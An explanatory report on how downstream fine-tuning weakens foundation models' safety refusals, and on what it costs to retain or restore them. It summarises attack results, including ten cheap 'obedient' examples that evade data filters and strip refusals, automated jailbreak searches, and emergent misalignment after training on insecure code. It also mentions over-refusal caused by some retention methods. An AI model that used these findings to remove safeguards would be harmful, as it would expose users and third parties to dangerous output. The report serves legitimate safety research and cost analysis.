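# Who pays to preserve safety behaviour when foundation models are customized downstream

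## What happens to a model's safety behaviour when another company customizes it?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on very broad data, that other companies use as the base for their own products. A few developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, train these models, and many more companies adapt them to particular jobs, such as answering a bank's customers or summarizing court files. Developers also pay for extra training so that their finished chat models normally decline to explain things like how to poison a relative. Safety behaviour is what a model has learned to do or refuse in order to avoid harm.

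When another company trains the model further, part of its safety behaviour can disappear. Preserving that behaviour, testing for its loss or repairing the damage costs money, and if nobody pays, others bear the harm. Who should pay is a question of economics and law, but the answer depends a good deal on the technical question of how much safety behaviour customization destroys and how easily the company doing it can tell.

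### The parties

A hypothetical firm sells software to medical clinics and wants to offer an assistant that drafts replies to patients' messages. It cannot afford to train a foundation model from scratch, so it takes an existing chat model and trains it on several thousand old messages, each paired with a reply that medical staff approved. It then sells the assistant to clinics by subscription.

The company that trained the original model is the developer, and the software firm is the customizer. The model may run on the developer's servers or on those of a cloud company, which is then the host. A clinic that offers the assistant to its patients is the deployer, and the developer may not know that the clinic exists. A company that customizes a model for its own use is both customizer and deployer. The assistant can harm patients and people with no connection to the clinic, such as a relative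 whom a patient poisons with its help. None of these people chose the model or can inspect it.

This arrangement is common. By January 2024, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon each offered, or had announced, a way for customers to train its models further, according to *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

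### How safety behaviour gets into a model

A language model is stored as a file of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. Given any text, these weights determine the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of one). The developer sets the weights in stages.

In pre-training, the developer adjusts the model's weights to better predict vast quantities of mostly unfiltered text. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge, but it follows instructions badly and has no particular tendency to refuse anything. The developer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. At this stage, the examples are instructions paired with good answers, including harmful instructions paired with refusals.

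Preference training usually follows. People or another model compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a second model to predict those judgments and then trains the chat model to score well with it. Direct preference optimization doesn't use this second model. Each training step makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected answer less probable, relative to a frozen reference model that limits how much the weights change. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) used this method on 5,000 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset; a commercial developer uses far more. When the prompt is harmful, the preferred answer is typically a refusal or a safer suggestion, and after enough such pairs a refusal becomes the likely response.

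The clinic firm's own fine-tuning uses the same machinery on much less data. In the notation of Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, each training example has a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions, such as "you are a clinic assistant"), a user message $u_i$ and a desired answer $a_i$. With $\theta$ for the weights the firm received and $\Delta\theta$ for the change it makes to them, training looks for

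$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\big(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta\big)$$

Fine-tuning looks for the change in the weights that makes the $m$ desired answers as probable as possible. It does this in many small steps, each of which adjusts the weights to make the answers in one batch of examples slightly more probable. Variants that use fewer computing resources, such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freeze the original weights and train a small add-on to them. Paramkusham's add-ons came to less than half a percent of each model's parameters and fitted on a consumer graphics card.

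The expression has no term for safety. If the firm's messages contain no harmful requests, two weight changes that improve the replies equally get the same score, even if one of them also makes refusals rarer. So safety behaviour survives only to the extent that the search happens not to change it.

### Which kinds of customization disturb it

Much customization leaves the model's weights unchanged. A company can write a system prompt or add retrieval, where software looks up relevant documents (such as a clinic's opening hours or its list of approved drugs) and pastes them into the prompt. The model keeps what the developer trained into it. Prompts do influence answers, but the effect was slight in the cases Qi and colleagues measured. Unmodified GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 5.5% of test requests under one routine system prompt and 4.5% under another.

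Fine-tuning is different because it changes the model's weights or adds to them. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads a dataset, the developer or cloud company trains the model on its own machines, and the customer receives an address for sending requests. The customer never holds the weights and controls little of the process; OpenAI let Qi and colleagues choose only the number of passes through the data. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, the customizer controls the whole process. Either route can cause a safety regression, a measurable loss of safety behaviour compared with the original model. Stanford HAI concluded that a closed model with a fine-tuning service is much closer in risk to an open model than the label "closed" suggests.

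In distillation, a customizer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. The smaller model has its own weights, so it can take over only what the collected answers contain. If the clinic firm collects answers about appointments and prescriptions, it will collect few refusals. Measurements on this point are scarce. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites work by Cloud and colleagues (2025) on behavioural traits that pass between models through seemingly unrelated training data. Reading the dataset may therefore not reveal everything the smaller model will learn from it.

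### The evidence on harmless data

Qi and colleagues made the problem widely known in October 2023. They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit, and used GPT-4 to grade the answers from 1 to 5. Their harmful-answer rate is the share of answers with the worst grade. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over popular, harmless public datasets. These were Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images. They used Meta's recommended settings for Llama-2.

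| Model | Harmless training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than other harmful requests. Deliberate attacks did much more damage. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Ten examples that trained the model to be obedient, with no offensive content, were about as effective and passed every data filter that the team tried. These attacks matter for the law of misuse, but the table covers the clinic firm's situation.

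These models are old now, but later measurements give little evidence that newer safety training holds up better. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a small Llama-3.2 model and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, five times for each combination, and tested every resulting model on 440 unsafe requests. Scores varied from run to run, but harmfulness rose substantially in every case. In *HyperSafe* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning raised average harmful rates from 1–5% to 19–31%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found substantial safety loss in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct even after training on grade-school math word problems, though less than after training on harmful data.

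A clinic software firm would not use Alpaca or Dolly, however. Both are broad sets of requests, and in the versions from which researchers have removed safety questions, every response complies with the request. Results from medicine, law and finance are closer to the commercial case, but they conflict.

In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,100 dangerous medical queries about subjects such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose, many of them worded as a clinician or forensic examiner might word them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe content in 1.6% of its answers. UltraMedical, a medical model from the same Llama-3.1 line, did so in 61.2%, and 47.5% of its answers contained concrete guidance that someone could act on. A different medical fine-tune of Llama-3.1 gave unsafe content in only 4.8%, which shows that medical versions of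 one model can differ widely in safety. Other groups had built and published these models using different data and recipes, so the 60-point gap between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and UltraMedical does not isolate the effect of medical training.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to a like-for-like comparison in *JMedEthicBench*. They tested Qwen3 models and medical versions made from them in three-turn adversarial conversations based on Japan Medical Association guidelines, and scored each answer from 1 to 10, with 10 the safest. At 8 billion parameters, the original model scored 5.60 and the medical version 4.50. The drop was larger at 32 billion parameters, from 6.40 to 4.85.

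Other studies find little or no loss. Paramkusham adapted three small models to health care, law and finance, then gave them 200 harmful requests without using any attack technique. Among the models that had prior safety training, compliance with these requests rose by 3.3 percentage points on average and by 10.3 in the worst case, Gemma-2 2B adapted to health care. *FinGuard* (2026) describes a tool for detecting breaches of financial rules that scored slightly higher on general safety benchmarks than Qwen3-8B, the model it was built on. That result is about recognizing unsafe text, which is a different skill from refusing to produce it.

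*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts by giving both harmful orders for a simulated hospital robot. Seven of the medical models were safer than their counterparts, and the average difference across the pairs was not statistically significant. UltraMedical was one of the seven, although it was less safe than its counterpart in the test by Li and colleagues.

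The findings conflict partly because most of these medical models descend from Llama models, which carried out forbidden orders in the robot test about 81% of the time on average and so had little safety behaviour left to lose. The written medical queries are the more relevant test for a firm whose product writes to patients, and the loss of safety behaviour on that test can be severe.

The kind of training data probably explains some of the rest. Paramkusham used exam questions, contract clauses, short classification tasks and some open-ended financial questions, while *HyperSafe* reports its largest losses after training on instruction-following and commonsense data. If open-ended requests paired with helpful replies do more harm than multiple-choice questions, the clinic firm is at higher risk, because its archive of patient messages consists of such pairs. The school mathematics result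 is a reason not to rely too much on this distinction.

The damage also depends on training settings. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) dispute that fine-tuning must harm safety and blame poor choices of learning rate, batch size and number of training steps. With better choices, they cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5%. Qi and colleagues had already noticed that larger learning rates and smaller batches tended to make the damage worse. These findings are the best argument that safety loss is not inevitable. But avoiding it takes skill, and a small software firm that tunes its settings for good clinic replies has no particular reason to choose those that preserve refusals.

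All the newer figures come from open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, because outsiders can inspect those models directly. The largest commercial models may hold up better or worse. For the models that small customizers can afford to adapt, the evidence suggests that well-meant fine-tuning often weakens safety behaviour. The loss seems to range from negligible to nearly total, and it probably can't be predicted reliably from the domain alone.

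### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Researchers have several explanations, and they are mostly compatible.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trace the weakness of safety training to the opening words of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful test instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The raw Llama-2 model, which had no safety training, answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully. When the team forced each of its answers to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate dropped to 2.1%. Text that opens with a refusal seldom goes on to comply, so a few tokens can have nearly the same effect as safety training. A token-by-token comparison also showed that the trained and raw models differed mainly at the start of an answer.

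Fine-tuning can quickly remove such a thin layer. When the same team fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful examples, the probabilities of the first few tokens shifted most, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. Because those examples were harmful, extending the result to a clinic's harmless messages is an inference. It seems reasonable, since several thousand replies that open with "Thank you for your message" push the first words of an answer away from "I cannot".

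The older explanation is forgetting. Neural networks tend to lose earlier abilities as training adds new ones, and refusals can be lost the same way. Fraser and colleagues tested this by keeping the questions from Alpaca and Dolly, replacing the human-written answers with the Llama model's own, and training the model on the result. The training procedure was the same, but the answers were no longer new to the model. Harmfulness stayed far lower than with the human-written answers, and one pass over the self-answered Dolly questions even made the model slightly safer. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from new content or a new style of answer, and little from the training process itself.

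Fine-tuned models may not fully forget their safety behaviour, though. According to *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*, safety behaviours remain in the model but move to less influential regions. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusal in an original model and strengthened it in fine-tuned versions, which then refused more. If the behaviour is still present, restoring it may be cheaper than building it was.

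Safety behaviour can also be lost unevenly over the course of training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked Qwen3-8B as it trained on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples, measuring how far its weights moved in the direction that deliberately harmful training would take them. The weights moved fastest early on, but the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the movement slowed, and the score fell below 1. A customizer that checks safety after a short trial run could get a reassuring result and then lose most of the safety behaviour in the full run.

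Another possible explanation is that safety behaviour erodes more when the developer's safety data resembles the customizer's data. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested this by safety-training their own versions of Llama-2-7B on different examples. One version learned from the 5,000 examples most similar to the later fine-tuning data, and another from the 5,000 least similar. Both began with harmful-answer rates of about 7%. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rate rose to 44.67% for the high-similarity version and 39.67% for the low-similarity version. When the team mixed some safety examples into the fine-tuning data, the gap widened to about ten points, with rates of 27.67% for the high-similarity version and 17.33% for the low-similarity version.

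Similarity seems to matter, but it explains only a minor part of the loss, since even the better version went from under 7% to almost 40%. With only 1,000 safety examples, the loss did not consistently rise with similarity, and a random selection did worse than the most similar one. The finding is also in some tension with that of Fraser and colleagues, who attributed the loss to novelty. However, the two teams measured different things (closeness to the safety examples, and distance from the model's own way of answering), and a dataset can have both problems.

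Whichever account is right, people cannot easily spot a risky dataset by reading it. Fraser and colleagues cite He and colleagues (2024), who searched harmless datasets for the examples that most damaged safety and found that many contained lists, bullet points or mathematical formats. Numbered instructions for taking a medicine would fit this pattern.

The last explanation covers a stranger failure called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly more broadly. Betley and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Fraser and colleagues summarize, fine-tuned a model to write insecure computer code, and it then gave badly misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect also occurs in models that handle images, and later harmless training may not fully reverse it. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*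 (2026) gives an example in which a narrowly trained model described a skydiving scene that was not in the picture. After further training on harmless examples, it stopped inventing the scene but produced a judgmental, stereotyped description.

This account does not explain the figures for Alpaca or Dolly, because those datasets are harmless and insecure code is not. But it is relevant to customizers who are careless but not malicious. If the clinic's archive contained a batch of wrong dosages, the model might learn other bad behaviour as well as the dosages. It is unclear how much bad material a realistic medical dataset would need to contain for this to happen.

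### A loss that ordinary checks miss

The clinic firm will test whether its assistant's replies are accurate and polite, and whether staff accept the drafts, because clinics pay for those things. It will hardly test refusals, since almost no patient message calls for one. Tests of quality alone can miss a loss of safety behaviour. In one of the Alpaca runs by Hsiung and colleagues, the model's harmful answers rose from 7% to 44.67% while its general quality score fell only from 7.01 to 6.89.

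A quick safety check may miss weaknesses in a customized model. The medical version of Llama-2 that Chhabra and colleagues examined refused all 100 plainly harmful requests, but an automated search for wordings that defeat refusals still succeeded 31% of the time. Some of that weakness may have been in Llama-2 before anyone added medical data, which is a reason to run the same test on both the original and the customized model.

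Fraser and colleagues think most well-intentioned companies in this position are "likely unaware" that their product has become less safe. Qi and colleagues give the example of a tutoring chatbot for high-school students. Its maker trusts the original safety training and takes no precautions, and the chatbot ends up producing harmful material, which could lead to a lawsuit.

Training a model on a few thousand harmless examples can undo much of the safety behaviour that its developer may have used millions of preference judgments to instil. The customizer's accounts won't show the loss, because safety behaviour comes bundled with the model, usually without a price of its own. Its usual tests won't show it either, because a product like the clinic firm's still works as well as before on nearly every message it handles. By contrast, a firm that spoils an expensive physical component usually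 suffers for it, as a carmaker would discover in testing if it damaged the brakes it had bought.

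## What does it cost to keep or restore safety behaviour?

The clinic firm can deal with the loss of safety behaviour by adding safety examples to its training data, removing the most damaging examples, limiting how far training moves the model from the original, or repeating preference training. These measures, and the testing and review around them, are all retention work. For a small model, the computing costs very little. Most of the money goes to people who can judge whether an answer is safe. The work may also make the product worse or delay its release.

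### Prices

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the cost of one human preference judgment, or label, at $1 or more as of 2026, sometimes above $10, and the cost of a label from a frontier AI model at less than one cent. Human labels cost less in other projects. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents per pair. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, a human label cost 8.3 cents, while GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. AI labels used to cost more. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated 6 cents for an AI label and 67 cents for a human one.

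The price of human labels varies so much mainly because some judgments take longer and need more expertise. Most people can recognize a slur in a short comment, but it may take a clinician to decide whether an answer about heart medicine would help a worried carer or a poisoner. If the clinician costs $100 an hour and needs three minutes, the label costs $5.

Training needs a processor such as Nvidia's H100, which companies usually rent. Amazon's cloud price list, *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, showed $5.19 an hour in the United States ahead of an update due in October 2026. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), revised on 11 October 2026, shows $5.97 for the same product. Other suppliers charge less, and the market price index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* stood at $2.82. Finding a processor can be harder than paying for it,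 and the same page marks on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

Prices for outside safety testing are scarce. CostBench's *AI Security & Red-Teaming Software Pricing 2026* compares nine products but gives annual prices for only four, which range from $0 to $200,000 with a median of $31,250. Four prices are weak evidence, and a software licence may not cover the people who write test questions about medicines and read the answers. Some specialized tests cost far more. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), an evaluator testing models on serious, unpublished software flaws would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. A customized coding model might need that test, though a clinic assistant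 wouldn't.

### A worked example

Suppose the firm puts its 8-billion-parameter model through preference training on 20,000 pairs of answers. If a prompt and one answer together run to 500 tokens, the pairs contain 20 million tokens. Running text through a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and working out how to change the weights takes about four more. Direct preference optimization also runs the frozen reference model, which adds another two. The total is

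$$8 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{7}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{18} \text{ operations.}$$

An H100 running at about 40% of its rated speed performs roughly $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, so it would finish the job in 53 minutes, at a cost of about $5 at $5.97 an hour. Labelling the 20,000 pairs costs $100,000 with human labels at $5 a pair, or $200 with AI labels at one cent a pair.

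The compute estimate is optimistic. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model on 4 million tokens took 1 hour 49 minutes. The same arithmetic predicts about seven minutes, and the run may have used several processors, which would make the underestimate larger. Training all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model also takes more memory than one H100 has, so the firm would need several H100s or a method that uses less memory, such as LoRA. But even if the estimate is 100 times too low, the bill is only about $530.

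The price of human labels matters much more. At Skywork's prices, 20,000 labels would cost between $2,000 and $14,000, compared with more than $200,000 at the textbook's upper figure. AI labels avoid most of this expense, but someone still has to check them. The textbook describes AI preference data as low in noise and high in bias, which means the labels are consistent, but a model that misjudges one kind of request will probably misjudge it every time. If a clinician reviews 1,000 of the 20,000 pairs at $5 each, the review costs $5,000, or 25 times as much as the AI labels.

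Human checking of training data would be a poor place to save money. When the Skywork team added 12 million unchecked pairs to its starting data, performance hardly improved. Human effort accounted for most of the gains, though it went into only a couple of percent of the final data. The team was training a model to score answers in general, so the result may not carry over fully to safety.

| Cost | With human labels | With AI labels |
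|---|---|---|
| Labels for 20,000 pairs | $100,000 | $200 |
| Expert review of 1,000 pairs | included in the labels | $5,000 |
| Rented processors | $5–530 | $5–530 |
| Testing software for a year, at CostBench's median | $31,250 | $31,250 |
| Total | about $131,000 | about $37,000 |

With free testing software, the second total drops below $6,000. Neither total includes pay for the engineers who run the training, any loss in product quality, or delay. Skywork's annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, and at that pace labeling 20,000 pairs takes seven to ten weeks. That delay could cost a small company more in lost sales than it pays for the labels.

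The firm may not need 20,000 pairs, though. Several cheaper methods recover much of the lost safety behaviour, and they differ in what the firm must know about the model.

### Adding safety examples

The cheapest method is to mix harmful requests with safe replies into the fine-tuning data. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They took 2,000 harmful questions from an Anthropic dataset, had GPT-3.5 turn them into instructions and write safe answers, and checked the answers by hand. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 everyday ones from Alpaca and trained three models. In a manual check of 50 malicious instructions, LLaMA 7B trained without safety examples gave unsafe answers to 44. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed.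 With 2,000 examples, however, the model was wrongly cautious about more than half of 50 harmless questions, on subjects such as killing weeds.

Those models had no safety training to begin with, so the experiment was about creating safety behaviour, not preserving it. *GR-SAP*, by Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), is the better guide for the clinic firm. They fine-tuned four chat models on five tasks, including school mathematics and medical exam questions, with safety examples making up 10% of the data. A checking model then judged the chat models' answers to safety test questions, and the table gives the percentage it flagged as harmful, averaged over the tasks.

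| Safety examples | OLMo2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 6.28 | 16.41 | 45.54 |
| Aegis (public) | 2.53 | 3.62 | 11.78 | 12.81 |
| BeaverTails (public) | 14.01 | 31.60 | 42.21 | 43.42 |
| Written by the model itself | 0.50 | 0.58 | 10.70 | 13.68 |
| Developer's original data | 0.60 | not public | not public | not public |

BeaverTails made three of the four models much worse. A small firm that downloaded a public safety dataset and followed the usual advice could end up with a more dangerous product than if it had done nothing.

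Safety examples written by the model itself worked better. Fang and colleagues prompted each model to write safety-related requests and answer them, then used a second model to find the unsafe answers and replace them with safe ones. Llama 3's harmful rate was 0.58% when they replaced the unsafe answers and 4.99% when they only deleted them. Accuracy on the customer's task usually fell by less than one percentage point, though Mistral, for example, lost about four points on the medical exam. Raising the share of safety data to 30% also increased Llama 3's harmful rate on one test from 0.86% to 8.07%.

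Almost any firm that customizes a model can use this method, because the firm chooses what data to upload even with hosted fine-tuning. But it can find out which examples suit a particular model only by testing.

### Screening the training data

A customizer can also remove the examples that weaken safety most from the training data. Ordinary content filters are little help because these examples look harmless. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare the model's internal activity when it complies with harmful requests and when it refuses them, then score each training example by how far it would push the model towards complying. They found that fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones but had become more inclined to comply with both. Open-ended questions with long answers tended to weaken safety most, which adds to the worry about the clinic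 firm's archive.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) use a related signal, the gradient, which is the change that training on an example would make to the weights. They compared the gradients of 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, with those of known unsafe answers, and removed the 20% of examples whose gradients matched most closely. Scoring the whole dataset took about an hour on eight H100s, which costs roughly $49 at the price IntuitionLabs gives. They then trained small models on the remaining data and attacked them with an automated search for text that defeats refusals.

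| Training data | Qwen | Llama | Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38% | 48% |
| 20% removed by an AI judge reading the text | 47.3% | 39% | 46% |
| 20% removed by gradient | 37% | 30% | 41% |

The figures are the shares of attacks that succeeded. After screening, performance on other tasks mostly stayed close to that of models trained on all the data, but on this test screening left most of the weakness in place. Losing a fifth of the data may hurt performance more when a firm has a few thousand examples instead of nearly a million.

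Both methods need a reference set of unsafe answers. DataShield also needs access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed model cannot use it. Reddy and colleagues scored their data with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters, and the result helped larger models from other families. A customer might therefore be able to screen data for a closed model with a small open one, although the team tested only open-weight models.

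### Training that stays close to the original

The fine-tuning objective in the previous section had no term for safety. Continual-learning methods, which researchers developed to counter forgetting, can supply one. An example is dark experience replay (DER). Before fine-tuning, the trainer stores some harmful requests $x$ together with $z$, the scores that the original model gives to each possible next token when it refuses. Training then minimizes

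$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\big[\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss on the customer's examples, $f_\theta(x)$ stands for the scores of the model in training, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight safety gets. The second term grows whenever the model drifts from its original way of refusing.

In *Unforgotten Safety* (December 2025), Alssum, Itani and colleagues compared six such methods. They first gave LLaMA2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that sound dangerous. They then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, judging the sentiment of film reviews, or writing Python code. In the table, "harmful" is the percentage of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer, averaged over three safety tests, and "task" is the model's score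 on the task it was fine-tuned on.

| Method | Maths: harmful / task | Reviews: harmful / task | Code: harmful / task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
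| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |

The three best methods for safety (DER, A-GEM and Refresh Learning) all store safety examples. A-GEM uses them to block any update that would make the model worse on them, and Refresh Learning trains on them again, with a step that makes the model forget information that matters less. Learning without Forgetting needs no safety data, because it keeps the new model's internal representation of the customer's own examples close to the original model's. Two other methods did worse: elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for safety, and MagMax, which merges the safety-trained and task-trained models after training.

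The team also replaced 10% of the customer's data with harmful examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics then produced a harmful rate of 76.7%, compared with 2.3% for DER and 2.7% for learning without forgetting. When the share of harmful examples reached 20%, the rate for learning without forgetting rose to 55.6%. DER also reduced the harmful rate after mathematics training in other models, from 83.7% to 7.1% in Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% in Gemma-2B.

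DER used 250 stored examples for mathematics and reviews and 500 for code, which is 5% of the customer's data. Using 50 examples instead of 250 raised the harmful rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%. DER also caused over-refusal. After training on the partly harmful data, its mathematics model refused 14.4% of safe prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 3.0% for learning without forgetting. A clinic would notice this, because patients often have good reasons to ask about overdoses and poisons.

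These results are the best evidence that retention can be both cheap and effective, but they come from favourable conditions. The researchers had done the safety training themselves, so they could store examples from the data they had used. A developer that hosts fine-tuning can do the same. A customizer with an open-weight model can compute the scores that DER needs, but must find its own safety examples. A customer of a closed model can neither compute the scores nor draw on the original safety data.

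### Full preference training and the alignment tax

A new round of preference training is the most expensive option, but it can recover much of a model's safety behaviour, or add more than the original model had. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 public safety examples, first with ordinary fine-tuning and then with direct preference optimization. The model's score on StrongREJECT, a test of refusals, rose from 56.6 to 99.9, but its score for following instructions fell from 67.3 to 43.3.

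Researchers call this loss the alignment tax, or safety tax. Sun and colleagues define it as the drop in a model's performance on general tests after safety training. In their experiment, the size of the drop depended heavily on the test. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, fell only from 71.1 to 69.0. A firm that checked only MMLU would think safety training had barely affected the model's performance.

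The biggest losses occur in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one such model separately on three safety datasets. Its average safety score rose from 38.3% to at least 98.4% each time, but its reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to 40.7%, 21.1% and 18.5%. The lowest accuracy came from training on a dataset of short, direct refusals.

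Much of this accuracy loss seems avoidable. When Xie and colleagues had the model rephrase the safety data in its own words before training on it, accuracy recovered to between 42% and 49%, and safety stayed above 96%. This fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that training on a model's own answers does less damage than training on unfamiliar ones. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to trigger refusals, so a firm that trains on thousands may be paying for data that mainly harms its product.

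Sun and colleagues reduced the loss of ordinary abilities differently. They used a few hundred general examples to find the directions of weight change that affect those abilities, and removed those directions from each safety update. Llama's instruction-following score was then 57.7 instead of 43.3, with a refusal score of 94.5. On Qwen2.5-7B, the method restored nearly all of the lost instruction-following and kept the safety gain. It lengthened an ordinary fine-tuning run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, which adds a few dollars per processor. Mixing in 10,000 general examples, the more familiar remedy, took over four hours and lost much of the safety gain.

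The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the tax depends on how people train and test a model, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. That seems right, but a customizer needs more than an average score. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), preference training reduced performance on some tasks much more than others. The drop was largest on a routing task, whose format was least like the wordy style at issue in the training, and smallest on an information-extraction task. The clinic firm would have to measure the tax on its own replies.

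For a company with paying customers, lost business can easily be the largest cost. If a clinic cancels because the assistant has stopped following instructions, the company loses more than it spent on processors.

### Paying again

All of these costs recur. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) points out that companies keep adapting their models to new knowledge and requirements, and that each round of fine-tuning puts safety behaviour at risk again. The clinic firm will probably retrain when it has a new batch of messages or when medical guidance changes.

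A firm can reuse some of what it bought the first time. Harmful requests and good refusals remain valid until the firm's safety policy changes, so a second round on the same base model may need only a few dollars of computing, a new screening of the added messages, and testing. Switching to a new base model is more expensive. DER's stored scores and any examples the old model wrote are specific to that model. Both are cheap to regenerate, but someone must review them again, and the best mixture for the old model may be wrong for the new one. With hosted fine-tuning, the customer may not get to choose when to switch, because the host can retire a model.

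If a firm using the AI-label route updates its model four times in a year, the testing licence covers all four rounds, but the $37,000 annual cost may not include enough of the expert's time. Four reviews of 1,000 pairs would add $15,000.

### The data that developers keep

A customizer could avoid much of this work by mixing in the developer's own safety data, the pairs of answers used to train the model, but it usually can't get them. Fang and colleagues note that developers rarely disclose this data, even when they publish the weights. Of the four models in their study, only OLMo2 came with its training data.

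A small firm cannot afford to replace the original data at full scale. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) cites an estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2. Examples generated by the model itself partly solve the problem. On OLMo2, they preserved safety as well as the original data did, with harmful response rates of 0.50% and 0.60%. But this was an easy test, since OLMo2's rate reached only 0.95% with no safety examples. Outsiders cannot run the same comparison on models that lose much more safety, because their developers keep the original data secret.

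The developer has already paid for the data, and another copy costs it almost nothing. If 100 customizers each spent $100,000 on human labels, they would together spend $10 million, more than the Llama 2 estimate, on partial substitutes for data that already exists.

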